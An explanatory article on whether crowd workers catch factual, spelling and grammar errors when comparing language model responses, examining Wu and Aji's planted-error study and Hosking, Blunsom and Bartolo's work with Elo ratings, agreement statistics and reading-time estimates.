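# Do crowd workers notice factual and grammar errors in language model responses?

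## How people are asked to judge model responses, and why they might miss errors

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, often need to know which of two responses people prefer, as do researchers who compare finished models. They commonly pay people to choose, or invite the public to. For example, a worker who earns a small sum per pair might compare two responses to a question about how a US presidential election works. One response gives the total number of electors as 538 and the number needed to win as 270, all in two sentences. The other is longer and opens with a claim that the model searched a government website. It describes the Electoral College in clear, confident prose but wrongly gives the total as 270 and the number needed to win as 250.

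The wrong response is adapted from one that researchers at Anthropic wrote for a real test and paired with an honest "I don't know". In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report that models trained to predict crowd workers' choices strongly preferred the wrong answer. This may be partly because those models had learned only from machine-written responses. Other researchers, including Wu and Aji (2023) in *Style Over Substance*, have tested people directly, using responses with planted errors.

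### The judges and the task

A crowd worker is a non-expert who does small paid jobs through an online platform. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk usually get a fixed payment per task. Prolific recruits participants for research studies, Upwork is a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI supplies labelers to companies that train models. "Expert" has a looser meaning. Wu and Aji's experts were 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, which tells us more about their English than about their knowledge of any given question. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) called themselves experts in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, but put the word in quotation marks.

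The basic task is to compare two responses. In Wu and Aji's study, a worker on Mechanical Turk sees a question and two responses side by side, without the models' names, and picks the better response or declares a tie. The worker can't submit an answer for the first 20 seconds, a delay meant to make people read the responses. Most people need longer than that to read two responses of a hundred words each.

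At Anthropic, workers chatted with a model that offered two candidate replies at each turn. They picked the "more helpful and honest" reply and marked how strongly they preferred it. Bai and colleagues then discarded the pairs with the weakest preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained on human choices. OpenAI's labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time instead of comparing two, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

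Pay matters because a worker on a fixed rate per task earns less per hour when they stop to look something up. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very good work on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, but the Mechanical Turk workers were much faster and produced about 80% of the data.

Researchers screen workers in several ways. Wu and Aji admitted only US workers with more than 5,000 completed assignments and a success rate of at least 99%, and Hosking and colleagues wanted native English speakers with a perfect approval record on Prolific. Such records show that earlier clients accepted the work, but a client who could not tell careful judgments from careless ones would have accepted both. OpenAI tested candidates by comparing their rankings and their flagging of sensitive content with the researchers' own. Anthropic spot-checked workers' writing, conjecturing that people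 who write well also judge well. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Scale AI tracked each freelancer's performance on items that trusted labelers had already agreed on, which were mixed into the real work.

None of these procedures directly tests whether workers check facts. Anthropic told its workers that "lying isn't helpful", but Bai and colleagues did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred responses with dead links, which they could have noticed by clicking them.

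Most of the public information on how companies hire annotators is old. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reviewed the documentation of six model families from five companies and found little on how the companies select and train annotators, least of all in the recent reports. OpenAI added no information on this in its reports from GPT-4 onwards. Chalkidis also describes a growing reliance on feedback from models instead of people. Outsiders cannot tell from these documents whether the companies screen their human judges better or worse now than in 2022.

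### From choices to scores

Preference data, the collected choices, has two main uses. One is to rank models, usually with Elo ratings, a method from chess. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A against B is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. Suppose A stands at 1100 and B at 1000. The exponent is −0.25, 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, and A's expected score is 1/1.56, or 64%. Only the difference matters, so 1500 against 1400 gives the same result.

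After each comparison, a model's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score). Wu and Aji set K to 32, so A gains about 12 points if the judge picks it and loses about 20 if the judge picks B. The order of the comparisons affects the final ratings, so they repeated the calculation 10,000 times in random orders. If every model starts at 1000 and the judges choose at random, every model's rating ends up close to 1000.

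The other use is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, which takes a question and a response and returns a number, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. The reward model usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which assumes the same curve as Elo on a different scale:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

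Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two responses. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability it assigns to the choices people made. If one response's reward is one unit higher than the other's, the model predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time. Converting rewards to Elo points only requires changing the base from e to 10, so one reward unit is 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points, which is the factor Bai and colleagues give.

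Both calculations use only the worker's choice, not the reason for it, so a worker who never noticed the figure of 250 electors contributes the same data point as one who noticed it and didn't care.

Judges who click at random shrink the gap between a correct and an incorrect response, but judges who share a bad habit can reverse the ranking. Suppose careful judges would prefer the correct response 90% of the time, a gap of about 380 Elo points. If half the judges click at random, the correct response still ranks higher, but its win rate drops to 70% and the gap to about 150 points. If half the judges instead always choose the longer response, and the incorrect one is longer, the correct response wins only 45% of the time and ranks lower.

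Researchers often use Cohen's kappa to measure how much judges agree. It is the agreement beyond chance divided by the largest possible agreement beyond chance, or (observed − expected)/(1 − expected). Labelers in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) chose the same response in 72% of pairs. If coin flips would give 50% agreement, kappa is 0.22/0.50, or 0.44.

Agreement between judges is weak evidence that they noticed the errors, since two judges who always choose the longer response will agree every time. Screening judges doesn't necessarily raise agreement either. The labelers who produced the InstructGPT training data had passed OpenAI's screening test, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A separate group from the same suppliers, who had not taken the test, agreed 77% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowd workers on only about 63%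 of choices.

### Four explanations for a missed error

The simplest explanation for a missed error is careless responding, meaning that the judge did not read the material properly. Survey researchers' main tool for catching this is the attention check, an item whose right answer is obvious to anyone who reads it. Some checks tell the respondent which option to tick, and Kung et al. (2018) credit these with great success in screening out careless respondents. For model responses, a natural check is to show a response to a different question, as Hosking and colleagues did.

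Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009), in *Instructional manipulation checks*, designed a more demanding check. It looks like an ordinary question about sports, but the instructions tell the reader to ignore the question and click on the title. Of 213 participants, 46% failed. Participants had already said what they would pay for a cold soda on the beach, from either a fancy resort or a run-down grocery store. Those who passed offered the resort about a dollar more than the store ($3.04 against $2.05). Those who failed showed no reliable difference, which makes sense if they had skimmed past the few words that named the seller. In a second experiment, everyone who failed had to retry until they passed, and they then also offered the resort about a dollar more, so the problem had been their reading, at least for that task. Prolific's *Minimising noise and maximising your data quality* recommends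 this kind of check to researchers on its platform.

Satisficing is a subtler failure, in which respondents give a merely satisfactory answer when the best one would take real mental effort. Krosnick brought the idea into survey research in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991). Respondents who satisfice may only partially search their memory and weigh what they find, or they may skip both steps. Skipping both is hard to tell from carelessness, and Oppenheimer and colleagues present their check as a detector of satisficing. For model responses, it helps to reserve the word for the milder form, in which the judge reads both responses and then relies on an easy cue such as length or a confident tone. Hosking and colleagues expect annotators to do this, because fluency is easier to judge than factual accuracy.

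Or the judge may be unable to recognize the error. Someone who doesn't know how many electors there are can read both election answers closely and still have only the prose to judge by. But a lack of knowledge, time or sources explains missed factual errors much better than missed misspellings, because a native speaker can see that "healty" is misspelled without looking it up. If crowd workers also let misspellings pass, there must be another explanation.

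The last possibility is that the judge saw the error and preferred the response anyway. A user who wanted the gist of the Electoral College might reasonably prefer the fuller answer, even with its wrong totals. Instructions can encourage this. OpenAI told the InstructGPT labelers to prioritize helpfulness when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, so the same person could follow both instructions and make opposite choices.

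When instructions are vague, judges interpret them in their own ways. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each annotator could be consistent, so showing them the same item twice would not reveal the difference. Judges' priorities can also change how models rank. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) computed separate Elo scores for different preferences. GPT-4 ranked first overall but third on conciseness, where the older GPT-3.5 ranked first.

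Some evidence suggests that separate questions help. The crowd workers in *Safe RLHF* (2023) agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. This may be because people weigh the two qualities differently, or because narrower questions are easier to answer.

The four explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes the task:

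| Explanation | Fails attention checks? | Improves when asked only about accuracy? | Improves with more time or sources? | Changes the choice once told of the error? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careless responding | Yes | No, the judge still isn't reading | No, unless something forces the judge to read | Usually, if the correction gets the judge's attention |
| Satisficing | No | Partly, unless a confident tone also passes for accuracy | Little, unless checking becomes easy or worthwhile | Yes |
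| Inability to tell | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Different priorities | No | Yes, the judge reports the error | No | No |

These predictions assume that all judges miss errors for the same reason, but a real group will be a mixture. One person may also miss a wrong date out of ignorance and a misspelling out of haste. The accuracy column needs particular care, because a judge who cares more about other qualities can mark the response with the factual error as less accurate and still choose it overall. To detect this, an experimenter has to ask both which response is more accurate and which is better overall.

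Satisficing and inability are the hardest pair to separate, because the line between them depends on how much time and money a worker loses by checking. Looking up the number of electors takes under a minute. A worker paid by the hour who skips it is satisficing, but "unable" is close to a fair description of a worker who is paid a few cents per pair and has no search tool in the interface. Giving that worker more time at the same rate per task makes a check possible, but the worker still earns nothing extra for it. So if the worker catches no more errors, either explanation could still be right.

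## An experiment with planted errors: Wu and Aji

Wu and Aji tested whether judges notice errors by having OpenAI's GPT-4 write deliberately flawed responses. Because they knew which responses were wrong and in what way, they could check each group's preferences against the known errors. The study appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in the proceedings of COLING, a computational linguistics conference, in January 2025.

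### Twelve kinds of response

The questions come from a set of 80 that the developers of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, released for testing chatbots. Wu and Aji dropped the questions on mathematics, coding and numerical estimation because checking the answers takes extra effort. They also dropped the creative questions because tastes differ. They kept 40 questions that members of the public should be able to follow, such as how best to deal with stress.

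GPT-4 answered each question in six ways and at two lengths, about 100 words and about 50, which makes twelve kinds of response. The stress question shows what the errors look like:

| Kind of response | What Wu and Aji asked for | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | An ordinary answer | Exercise, a healthy diet, enough sleep, meditation, and support from friends, family or a professional |
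| Minor factual errors (one version with a single error, another with about three) | Small mistakes, such as made-up names or wrong numbers | Ten hours of sleep, and meditation with an invented professional called John Zen |
| Several major factual errors | About three serious mistakes | Ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix, and "Floga", a mix of flute-playing and yoga |
| Advanced learner of English | Two or three small spelling and grammar mistakes | "Whenevr feeling stressed, always remember to take deep breathes" |
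| Intermediate learner of English | Five or more major mistakes of grammar and fluency | "Deal with stress, you can do exercise regularly, practicing a meditation" |

Some of GPT-4's responses came back without the errors, so Wu and Aji reviewed all of them by hand and edited where necessary.

The labels describe the error categories only loosely. Wu and Aji describe the advanced learner's mistakes as spelling errors, but the example also has grammar mistakes ("a balance diet"). The minor factual errors vary widely in severity. One is ten hours of sleep, which is hardly an error, while another response recommends the "Ollivander Method", named after a Harry Potter character, and promises a magical solution to workplace conflict. Each kind of response is also a new text rather than the correct one with mistakes inserted. The advanced learner suggests deep breathing and a hobby but doesn't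 mention friends or therapists, so a worker who picks the correct response may prefer its advice.

Twelve kinds of response form 66 pairs. Showing each pair in both left-right orders for each of 40 questions gives 5,280 comparisons. The 377 crowd workers judged 14 comparisons each on average, so each comparison got about one judgment. The 20 experts judged ten each, 200 in total. They had the same instructions as the crowd workers but also attended two tutorials on the criteria.

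Wu and Aji also used two LLM judges, which are language models that compare responses in place of people. They used GPT-4 and, because it might favor its own writing, added Anthropic's Claude-1. Both models date from 2023, so their results are weak evidence about LLM judges today, but they are useful for comparison with the people in the study.

### Ratings and win rates

Each cell below gives the Elo rating of the long version and then of the short one. All ratings started at 1000.

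| Kind of response (long / short) | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 1091 / 970 | 1162 / 1029 | 1482 / 1096 | 1320 / 1052 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 / 1002 | 1137 / 964 | 1415 / 988 | 1265 / 997 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 / 952 | 1024 / 873 | 1206 / 851 | 1182 / 891 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 / 937 | 892 / 832 | 861 / 710 | 979 / 782 |
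| Advanced learner (mostly spelling) | 1041 / 941 | 1138 / 986 | 1213 / 824 | 1126 / 841 |
| Intermediate learner (grammar) | 1015 / 921 | 1108 / 855 | 771 / 582 | 904 / 662 |

The long correct response came first with all four. The crowd workers' ratings lie much closer together than anyone else's, between 921 and 1091. (Wu and Aji's text gives the range as 926 to 1086, which doesn't match their table, but five points at each end change nothing.)

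The formula from the previous section converts rating differences into expected win rates, which are easier to grasp. The percentages below are calculated from the ratings and are not counts of actual choices.

| Expected win rate of the first response over the second | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct over several major factual errors, both long | 59% | 83% | 97% | 88% |
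| Correct over several major factual errors, both short | 55% | 76% | 90% | 83% |
| Long correct over short correct | 67% | 68% | 90% | 82% |
| Long with several major factual errors over short correct | 58% | 31% | 21% | 40% |
| Correct over misspellings, both long | 57% | 53% | 82% | 75% |
| Correct over bad grammar, both long | 61% | 58% | 98% | 92% |

In the first row, the gap between the two responses is 66 points for the crowd workers (1091 − 1025). That gives a probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−66/400)), or 0.59, that they prefer the correct response. So they would pick a response like the one about coffee and Floga over a correct one of the same length in roughly two cases out of five. For the experts, the gap is 270 points.

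Wu and Aji don't give margins of error, but a rough estimate is possible. Two hundred expert comparisons involve 400 responses, or about 33 for each of the twelve kinds, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 0.5/√33, or about 9 percentage points. Near 50%, one percentage point corresponds to about 7 Elo points, so each expert rating has a standard error of roughly 60 points. The crowd workers made 880 comparisons for each kind, which gives a standard error of about 12 points, and probably a little more because the same people and questions recur.

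A difference between two ratings is less certain than either rating alone. The standard error of a difference is about 85 points for the experts and 17 for the crowd workers, and a difference less than twice its standard error could easily be chance. By this standard, the gap between correct responses and those with major factual errors is real for both groups, but the experts' 137-point preference for a short correct response over a long one with major errors could easily be chance.

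Wu and Aji defend the small expert sample by citing the US Chess Federation, which considers 25 games enough to assess a player. Each kind of response had at least 28. The rule may be sensible for chess, but meeting it doesn't reduce the margin of error.

The expert ratings probably also understate how strongly the experts felt. With K set to 32, each comparison moves a rating only about 5% of the remaining distance to the level that would match its win rate. After 33 comparisons, a rating has moved roughly four-fifths of the way, whereas 880 are more than enough for it to reach that level. In one scenario in *Elo Uncovered* (2023), a study of how reliable Elo scores are for language models, raising K from 1 to 16 widened the gap between the best and worst of three models from 267 points to 376. So the true contrast between experts and crowd workers on factual errors may be larger than 270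 points against 66.

### Factual errors against length

According to the abstract, judges rate responses with factual errors more favorably than responses that are too short or contain grammatical errors. This is true of only some of the judges.

The crowd workers did favor length, rating long responses with major factual errors 55 points above short correct ones. The experts and both LLM judges rated the short correct responses higher, although GPT-4 rated long responses with several *minor* errors (1206) above short correct ones (1096).

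On grammar, the claim doesn't really hold for either group of people. The crowd workers rated responses with major factual errors only 10 points above those with bad grammar (1025 to 1015), a difference well within chance. The experts rated bad grammar far above major factual errors (1108 to 892), so they would choose the ungrammatical but accurate response 78% of the time. Only the language models fit this half of the claim. GPT-4 rated major factual errors 90 points above bad grammar, and Claude-1 rated them 75 points above.

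Crowd workers preferred the correct response to every flawed response of the same length, with one exception. Among short responses, those with one minor factual error scored 32 points higher than the correct ones, but that difference is just within the range of chance, so the experiment does not show that crowd workers like errors. They are better described as close to indifferent to errors, with a moderate preference for longer responses. Several major factual errors lowered a long response's score by 66 points, while cutting a correct response to half its length lowered its score by 121.

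Preferring longer responses isn't necessarily a mistake, because a correct response of 100 words usually contains more useful information than one of 50. Wu and Aji expected judges to favor longer responses because the criteria included the level of detail. The experts penalized the short correct response by 133 points, about as much as the crowd workers did. The crowd workers differed from the experts in giving length more weight than accuracy.

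Wu and Aji conclude that the experts had the weakest bias toward length. The longer response won 51.9% of the time with the experts, 57.1% with the crowd workers, 66.8% with Claude-1 and 67.9% with GPT-4. But the ratings suggest that the experts had a stronger bias than the crowd workers. Averaged over the six kinds of response, the short version lost 154 points with the experts and 93 with the crowd workers. The ratings are probably the better guide, because the win shares cover all pairs, including those in which both responses have about 100 words and one is longer by only a few, so the experiment is not good evidence that experts care less about length.

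These numbers don't fit the simplest account of careless workers, in which some people judge as the experts do and the rest click at random. To produce the crowd's 59% on major factual errors, compared with the experts' 83%, about 29% of the crowd workers would have to judge like experts. But that mixture would prefer the long correct response to the short correct one only 55% of the time, and the crowd workers preferred it 67% of the time. Random clicking should weaken every preference in the same proportion, but the preference for length hardly weakened.

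Many workers must therefore have responded to length, or to something that goes with it. This doesn't prove that they read the responses, because anyone can see which of two texts is longer without reading either, and a worker in a hurry might well decide that way.

### Spelling and grammar

Misspellings lowered a long response's score by 50 points with crowd workers and 24 with experts. Bad grammar lowered it by 76 points with crowd workers and 54 with experts. The expert figures are too imprecise to show that experts penalize these errors less, but for long responses there is no sign that experts penalize them more than crowd workers do.

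The results were different for short responses, where bad grammar lowered scores by 174 points with the experts and only 49 with the crowd workers. Five major mistakes are harder to overlook in 50 words than in 100, so if the experts read everything, their penalty should rise in this way. The 174 may also be partly luck, since it is only about twice its standard error. The penalty for misspellings stayed small in both groups, at 43 points for the experts and 29 for the crowd workers.

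So for spelling, the overall ratings don't show a failing unique to crowd workers. Someone with a master's degree can surely see that "overral" is wrong, so an expert who lets it pass in an overall judgment may have reasonably decided that sound advice matters more than spelling. The crowd workers might have decided the same, but we can't tell from the overall ratings.

Wu and Aji collected written reasons from GPT-4 but not from people, so there is more evidence of what GPT-4 noticed. In the example about workplace conflict, it compared the long response that recommends the Ollivander Method with a short, accurate one containing language mistakes. Its justification mentioned the odd method, connected it with Harry Potter and suggested that it might be a typographical error. GPT-4 clearly noticed the error but gave it little weight, choosing the long response anyway and citing its greater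 detail.

### Separate scores for accuracy, helpfulness and language

Wu and Aji did ask people about accuracy directly. In their Multi-Elo Rating System, judges compare two responses on accuracy, helpfulness and language, and each quality gets its own Elo rating. Wu and Aji propose the system mainly as a better way to evaluate models, but it also provides evidence on whether workers noticed the errors and cared more about other qualities.

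The screen, which Wu and Aji reproduce in the preprint, defined accuracy as factual correctness and logical consistency, and language as clarity, coherence, grammar, syntax and tone. For each quality the worker could choose either response or mark the two as exactly the same. These are the ratings for accuracy and language:

| Kind of response (long / short) | Accuracy, crowd workers | Accuracy, experts | Language, crowd workers | Language, experts |
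| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 1056 / 963 | 1180 / 1040 | 1036 / 1007 | 1109 / 1068 |
| Several major factual errors | 1030 / 955 | 963 / 787 | 1023 / 982 | 1010 / 879 |
| Advanced learner (mostly spelling) | 1028 / 979 | 1121 / 971 | 1004 / 994 | 1039 / 863 |
| Intermediate learner (grammar) | 1015 / 956 | 1076 / 898 | 991 / 930 | 992 / 884 |

Among crowd workers, the long correct response scored 26 points higher on accuracy than the long one with major factual errors, an expected win rate of 54%. Among experts, it scored 217 points higher, an expected win rate of 78%. For the short responses, the gap among crowd workers was 8 points.

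The gap shrank from 66 points to 26 once the crowd workers had a place to record what they noticed. If they had noticed the errors but cared more about other things, it should have grown, so different priorities can't account for much of their indifference to factual errors.

Length affected the crowd workers' accuracy judgments more than errors did. For accuracy, they rated the short correct response 93 points below the long correct one and 67 points below a long one with major factual errors. The 67-point gap implies that they would choose the response with errors as the more accurate of the two 60% of the time. Of the long responses in this table, they rated the intermediate learner's least accurate, though it has no planted factual errors.

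The language question is even more telling because crowd workers can answer it without looking anything up. They preferred the long correct response to the misspelled one 55% of the time and to the ungrammatical one 56% of the time. The same workers penalized both kinds of error more in their overall choices.

Wu and Aji write that the experts too had trouble recognizing spelling and grammar errors, and link this to earlier findings that people are insensitive to such errors. But the experts' ratings don't fit that explanation very well. Misspellings lowered a response's overall rating from the experts by 34 points and its language rating by 137, averaged across the long and short versions. The experts apparently noticed the misspellings but gave them little weight when choosing a winner, which is consistent with their having different priorities. For the crowd workers, misspellings lowered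 the overall rating by an average of 40 points and the language rating by 23.

The experts rated the long response with major factual errors below the short correct one for accuracy (963 to 1040), but slightly above it for helpfulness (1015 to 979). Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Still, the experts' ratings are at least coherent, since a response can be less accurate but more helpful. The crowd workers' ratings don't separate accuracy from helpfulness in this way.

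These conclusions are weakened by the test's layout. The three questions appeared side by side on one page, so the crowd workers were never asked to judge accuracy alone. A worker could decide which response was better overall and then choose it for all three questions. Even the experts didn't fully separate the qualities. They rated long responses with major factual errors 99 points below correct ones on *language*, although GPT-4 had not been instructed to make the English worse in those responses.

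GPT-4's ratings depended on whether Wu and Aji asked for all three judgments in a single prompt or used a separate prompt for each. With separate prompts, GPT-4 rated the short correct response more accurate than the long one with a minor factual error, 1158 to 1120. With the single prompt, it rated the long one more accurate, 1221 to 1146. The published comparison between people and GPT-4 uses the separate prompts, so GPT-4 had an easier format than the people did. The workers might have done better on a page that asked only which response contained more factual errors.

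### Did the workers read the responses?

The 20-second delay is too short for an average reader to read even two 50-word responses. Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies in *How many words do we read per minute?* and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most people between 175 and 300. At the average speed, two 50-word responses take about 25 seconds, not counting time to think. Two 100-word responses take about 50 seconds at that speed, 40 for a fast reader and almost 70 for a slow one.

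Brysbaert also cites older estimates of 450 words a minute for skimming a text for its ideas and 650 for scanning it for particular words. At those speeds, a worker could skim two long responses in 27 seconds or scan them in 18. The delay therefore does little to ensure that workers read the responses, since they could glance at both, or look at another browser tab, and submit as soon as the button became active.

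Many workers may have taken much longer. Wu and Aji don't report how long the workers spent, and the study had no attention checks. The experts needed about 20 minutes for their ten comparisons, or two minutes each. That is enough to read two long responses and still have a minute to think or look something up.

The difference in time makes the gap between the groups hard to interpret. The experts had more education, two tutorials and probably more time per comparison, and any of these could explain why they caught more factual errors. The results therefore don't prove that a master's degree makes people better at spotting falsehoods.

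Wu and Aji's description of the human judges as indecisive is misleading for the crowd workers. They base it on the judges' narrow range of ratings and readiness to declare ties, but the crowd workers declared a tie in only 9.3% of comparisons, against 20% for the experts. The crowd workers' ratings stayed near 1000 because their choices of winner contradicted one another.

The crowd workers chose the first response 45.9% of the time and the second 44.8%, so they weren't simply clicking on whichever came first, though people who click at random would also produce an even split. Wu and Aji call this split almost unbiased in their introduction and describe a notable preference for the first response in their analysis; the numbers support the introduction. The experts chose the first response 35.5% of the time and the second 44.5%, but with only 200 comparisons that difference could be luck.

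The preprint charts what should have been the easiest comparison, between a long correct response and a short one with several major factual errors. Accuracy and length both favor the correct response, but some crowd workers still chose the other one, which the experts and LLM judges rarely did. The ratings imply that crowd workers would choose correctly 71% of the time and experts 87%. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain choosing the short response well, at least when its errors are as blatant as Floga.

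The results mostly suggest that workers didn't read closely and that many judged by length. The best evidence is that they barely marked down misspellings, even when the question was about language. Some workers probably also couldn't recognize the errors, especially the minor factual ones, since few people would check whether John Zen exists. But the study doesn't show whether a worker never read the responses or read them and then chose the longer one. Finding out would require some record of reading, or a check that only an attentive worker could pass.

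### Low agreement, even with the experts

Agreement between crowd workers and experts was very low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.08. Given how often each group chose the first response, the second or a tie, they would agree about 38% of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.08 means they agreed about 43% of the time.

The experts agreed with GPT-4 hardly any better, at 0.09, and with Claude-1 at 0.14, so this result doesn't necessarily reflect badly on the crowd workers. Only the two LLM judges agreed moderately with each other, at 0.51. Many of the 66 pairs contain responses of similar quality, so two careful people could easily choose differently. The experts also declared ties often, which lowers their agreement with judges who seldom do. Wu and Aji don't report how often experts agreed with other experts, so we can't say how much agreement to expect from people who are trying hard.

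The two versions of the paper also differ on who the crowd workers were. The preprint says that Wu and Aji recruited them from five English-speaking countries and allowed each person up to 50 comparisons. The published version says that they recruited only from the United States and set the limit at 20. Both versions report 377 workers and the same ratings. The discrepancy probably doesn't affect the findings, but someone repeating the experiment would need these details.

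### Errors that GPT-4 wrote on request

GPT-4 wrote the planted errors on request, and listed and explained each one as it wrote. It could therefore identify these errors, at least while writing them, which gave it an advantage over the human judges. Its score of 97% on major factual errors is probably inflated for that reason. Claude-1, which didn't write the responses, scored 88%, not far above the experts' 83%.

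It is less clear how the results carry over to ordinary chatbot responses. Accidental mistakes are usually less absurd than flute yoga and may be harder to catch. On the other hand, three major errors in 100 words is a lot, and a worker who sees many such responses might stop taking any of them seriously. The 40 questions also exclude mathematics and code, where a worker can sometimes check a response by working through it. For everyday factual questions, though, workers who didn't object to ten cups of coffee a day as stress relief seem unlikely to catch a wrong date.

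## Workers who paid attention and still trusted confident answers: Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo

Wu and Aji couldn't tell whether a worker who didn't flag an error had read the response. Hosking and colleagues added a check for this to their experiments, and nearly every worker passed it. The workers still missed most of the factual errors that the researchers found, and missed the largest share in responses with a confident tone.

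### Ten kinds of error

Hosking and colleagues presented their work in 2024 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They collected ordinary responses, with no planted errors, to requests to summarize a news article, write a product description from a specification, or explain how to do something, such as make sloe gin. Four language models from 2023 generated most of the 900 responses, and the rest were reference texts from the datasets, such as summaries by professional writers.

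Two separate groups of Prolific workers judged the responses. One group gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The other group marked whether each response contained any of ten kinds of error, including factual errors, repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, spelling or grammar mistakes, and inconsistency with the request, such as a summary that changes a figure from the article. The workers lived in the UK or the US and had completed at least 100 earlier studies, according to Hosking (2024), in *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training*.

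The researchers asked the workers who marked errors to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the pay gave these workers little reason to. They earned £0.60 per pair of responses, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time, the worker had to read the request, which could be a whole news article, read both responses, and answer ten questions about each.

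### An attention check that almost everyone passed

Some pairs contained a mismatched response, which the same model had written for a different request. For example, a worker might see a summary of the right article next to a summary of the wrong one. Workers rated the mismatched response lower more than 97% of the time. Someone clicking at random would do so about half the time, so random clicking accounted for less than 6% of these judgments, even if it caused every failure.

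The check is easy, though, because a worker can spot a summary of the wrong article from its first line, without checking any claims. The pass rate therefore rules out widespread random clicking, but workers may still have skimmed. Other researchers can't count on such a high rate, since far fewer workers passed the attention checks in a 2025 experiment with summaries.

Workers also marked more factual errors in the mismatched responses, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement false and the researchers had told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers form a quick impression of the whole response, which influences their answers about particular errors. Wu and Aji's crowd workers may have done something similar when they answered three questions on one page.

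### Which errors lowered the overall scores

The researchers fitted a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall scores people gave when the other errors stayed the same. Refusals had the largest effect. Factual errors and inconsistencies with the request also lowered scores, but by much less. Hosking and colleagues conclude that a single overall score under-represents factual accuracy.

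That conclusion is probably right, but the regression exaggerates the contrast. It relates the overall scores to errors that other crowd workers *marked*, and those workers were much better at marking refusals than factual errors. If they missed most factual errors, many of the responses counted as error-free contain errors too. Comparing those responses with the marked ones then underestimates the effect of a factual error, even if the people who gave the overall scores cared about accuracy.

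The workers' agreement with one another supports this reading. Hosking and colleagues measured it with Gwet's AC1, which, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. They call the scores of 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors good, but 0.64 shows weaker agreement than it seems to. On a yes-or-no question, AC1 can be 0.64 only if individual workers marked factual errors in at least 13% of responses. The published rates average only 6%, because a response counted as wrong only if most of its four annotators marked it, and a tie counted as half. A worker who marked a factual error must therefore often have been the only one of the four to do so.

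The error markers also gave overall scores, which correlated more strongly with the marked errors than the other group's scores did. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to priming, meaning that people who have just looked for errors give them more weight. That may be true, but the same people supplied both the marks and the scores. A worker who wrongly believes that a response contains an error will mark that error and lower the score, which strengthens the correlation even if the worker gives errors no extra weight.

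The experiment provides no useful evidence about spelling and grammar. Hosking and colleagues report such errors in under 1% of responses, while the figures in their appendix average 1.1%, or about ten responses out of 900. That is too few to estimate an effect, so a weight of zero in the regression doesn't mean that workers tolerate bad grammar. The workers marked the errors themselves, so the rate would also be low if they had overlooked misspellings, although the models of 2023 rarely made any.

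### Confident and cautious versions

For their second experiment, the researchers varied the tone of the responses by giving the model an extra instruction, which the workers never saw. One instruction told the model to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another to answer assertively and persuasively, as if very knowledgeable. Two more asked for simple or complex language. With no extra instruction, one model answered a question about how to make sloe gin with a recipe, but wrongly described sloes, the fruit of the blackthorn, as "prune plums". With the cautious instruction, it replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and offered to explain ordinary gin instead.

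This produced 1,500 responses, which new groups of workers scored and marked for errors. The researchers themselves checked 300 responses for each kind of error to estimate the true number of errors. The factual error rates below leave out refusals, because the cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% of responses to 24%.

| Tone of the response | Factual errors, workers | Factual errors, researchers | Workers' rate as a share of the researchers' |
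| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No extra instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The researchers found the most errors in assertive responses, where the workers found the fewest. According to Hosking and colleagues, the true error rate was lower in cautious responses because these tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

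The researchers' figures come from small samples. The percentages are consistent with 6 errors in 48 cautious responses, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones. The gap between the workers' and researchers' figures grew by 17 percentage points from cautious to assertive responses, a little over twice the standard error of about 8. It grew by only 6 points from ordinary to assertive responses, which could easily be chance. This is reasonable evidence that workers judge cautious and assertive responses differently, but little evidence that an assertive tone misleads them more than a model's ordinary one.

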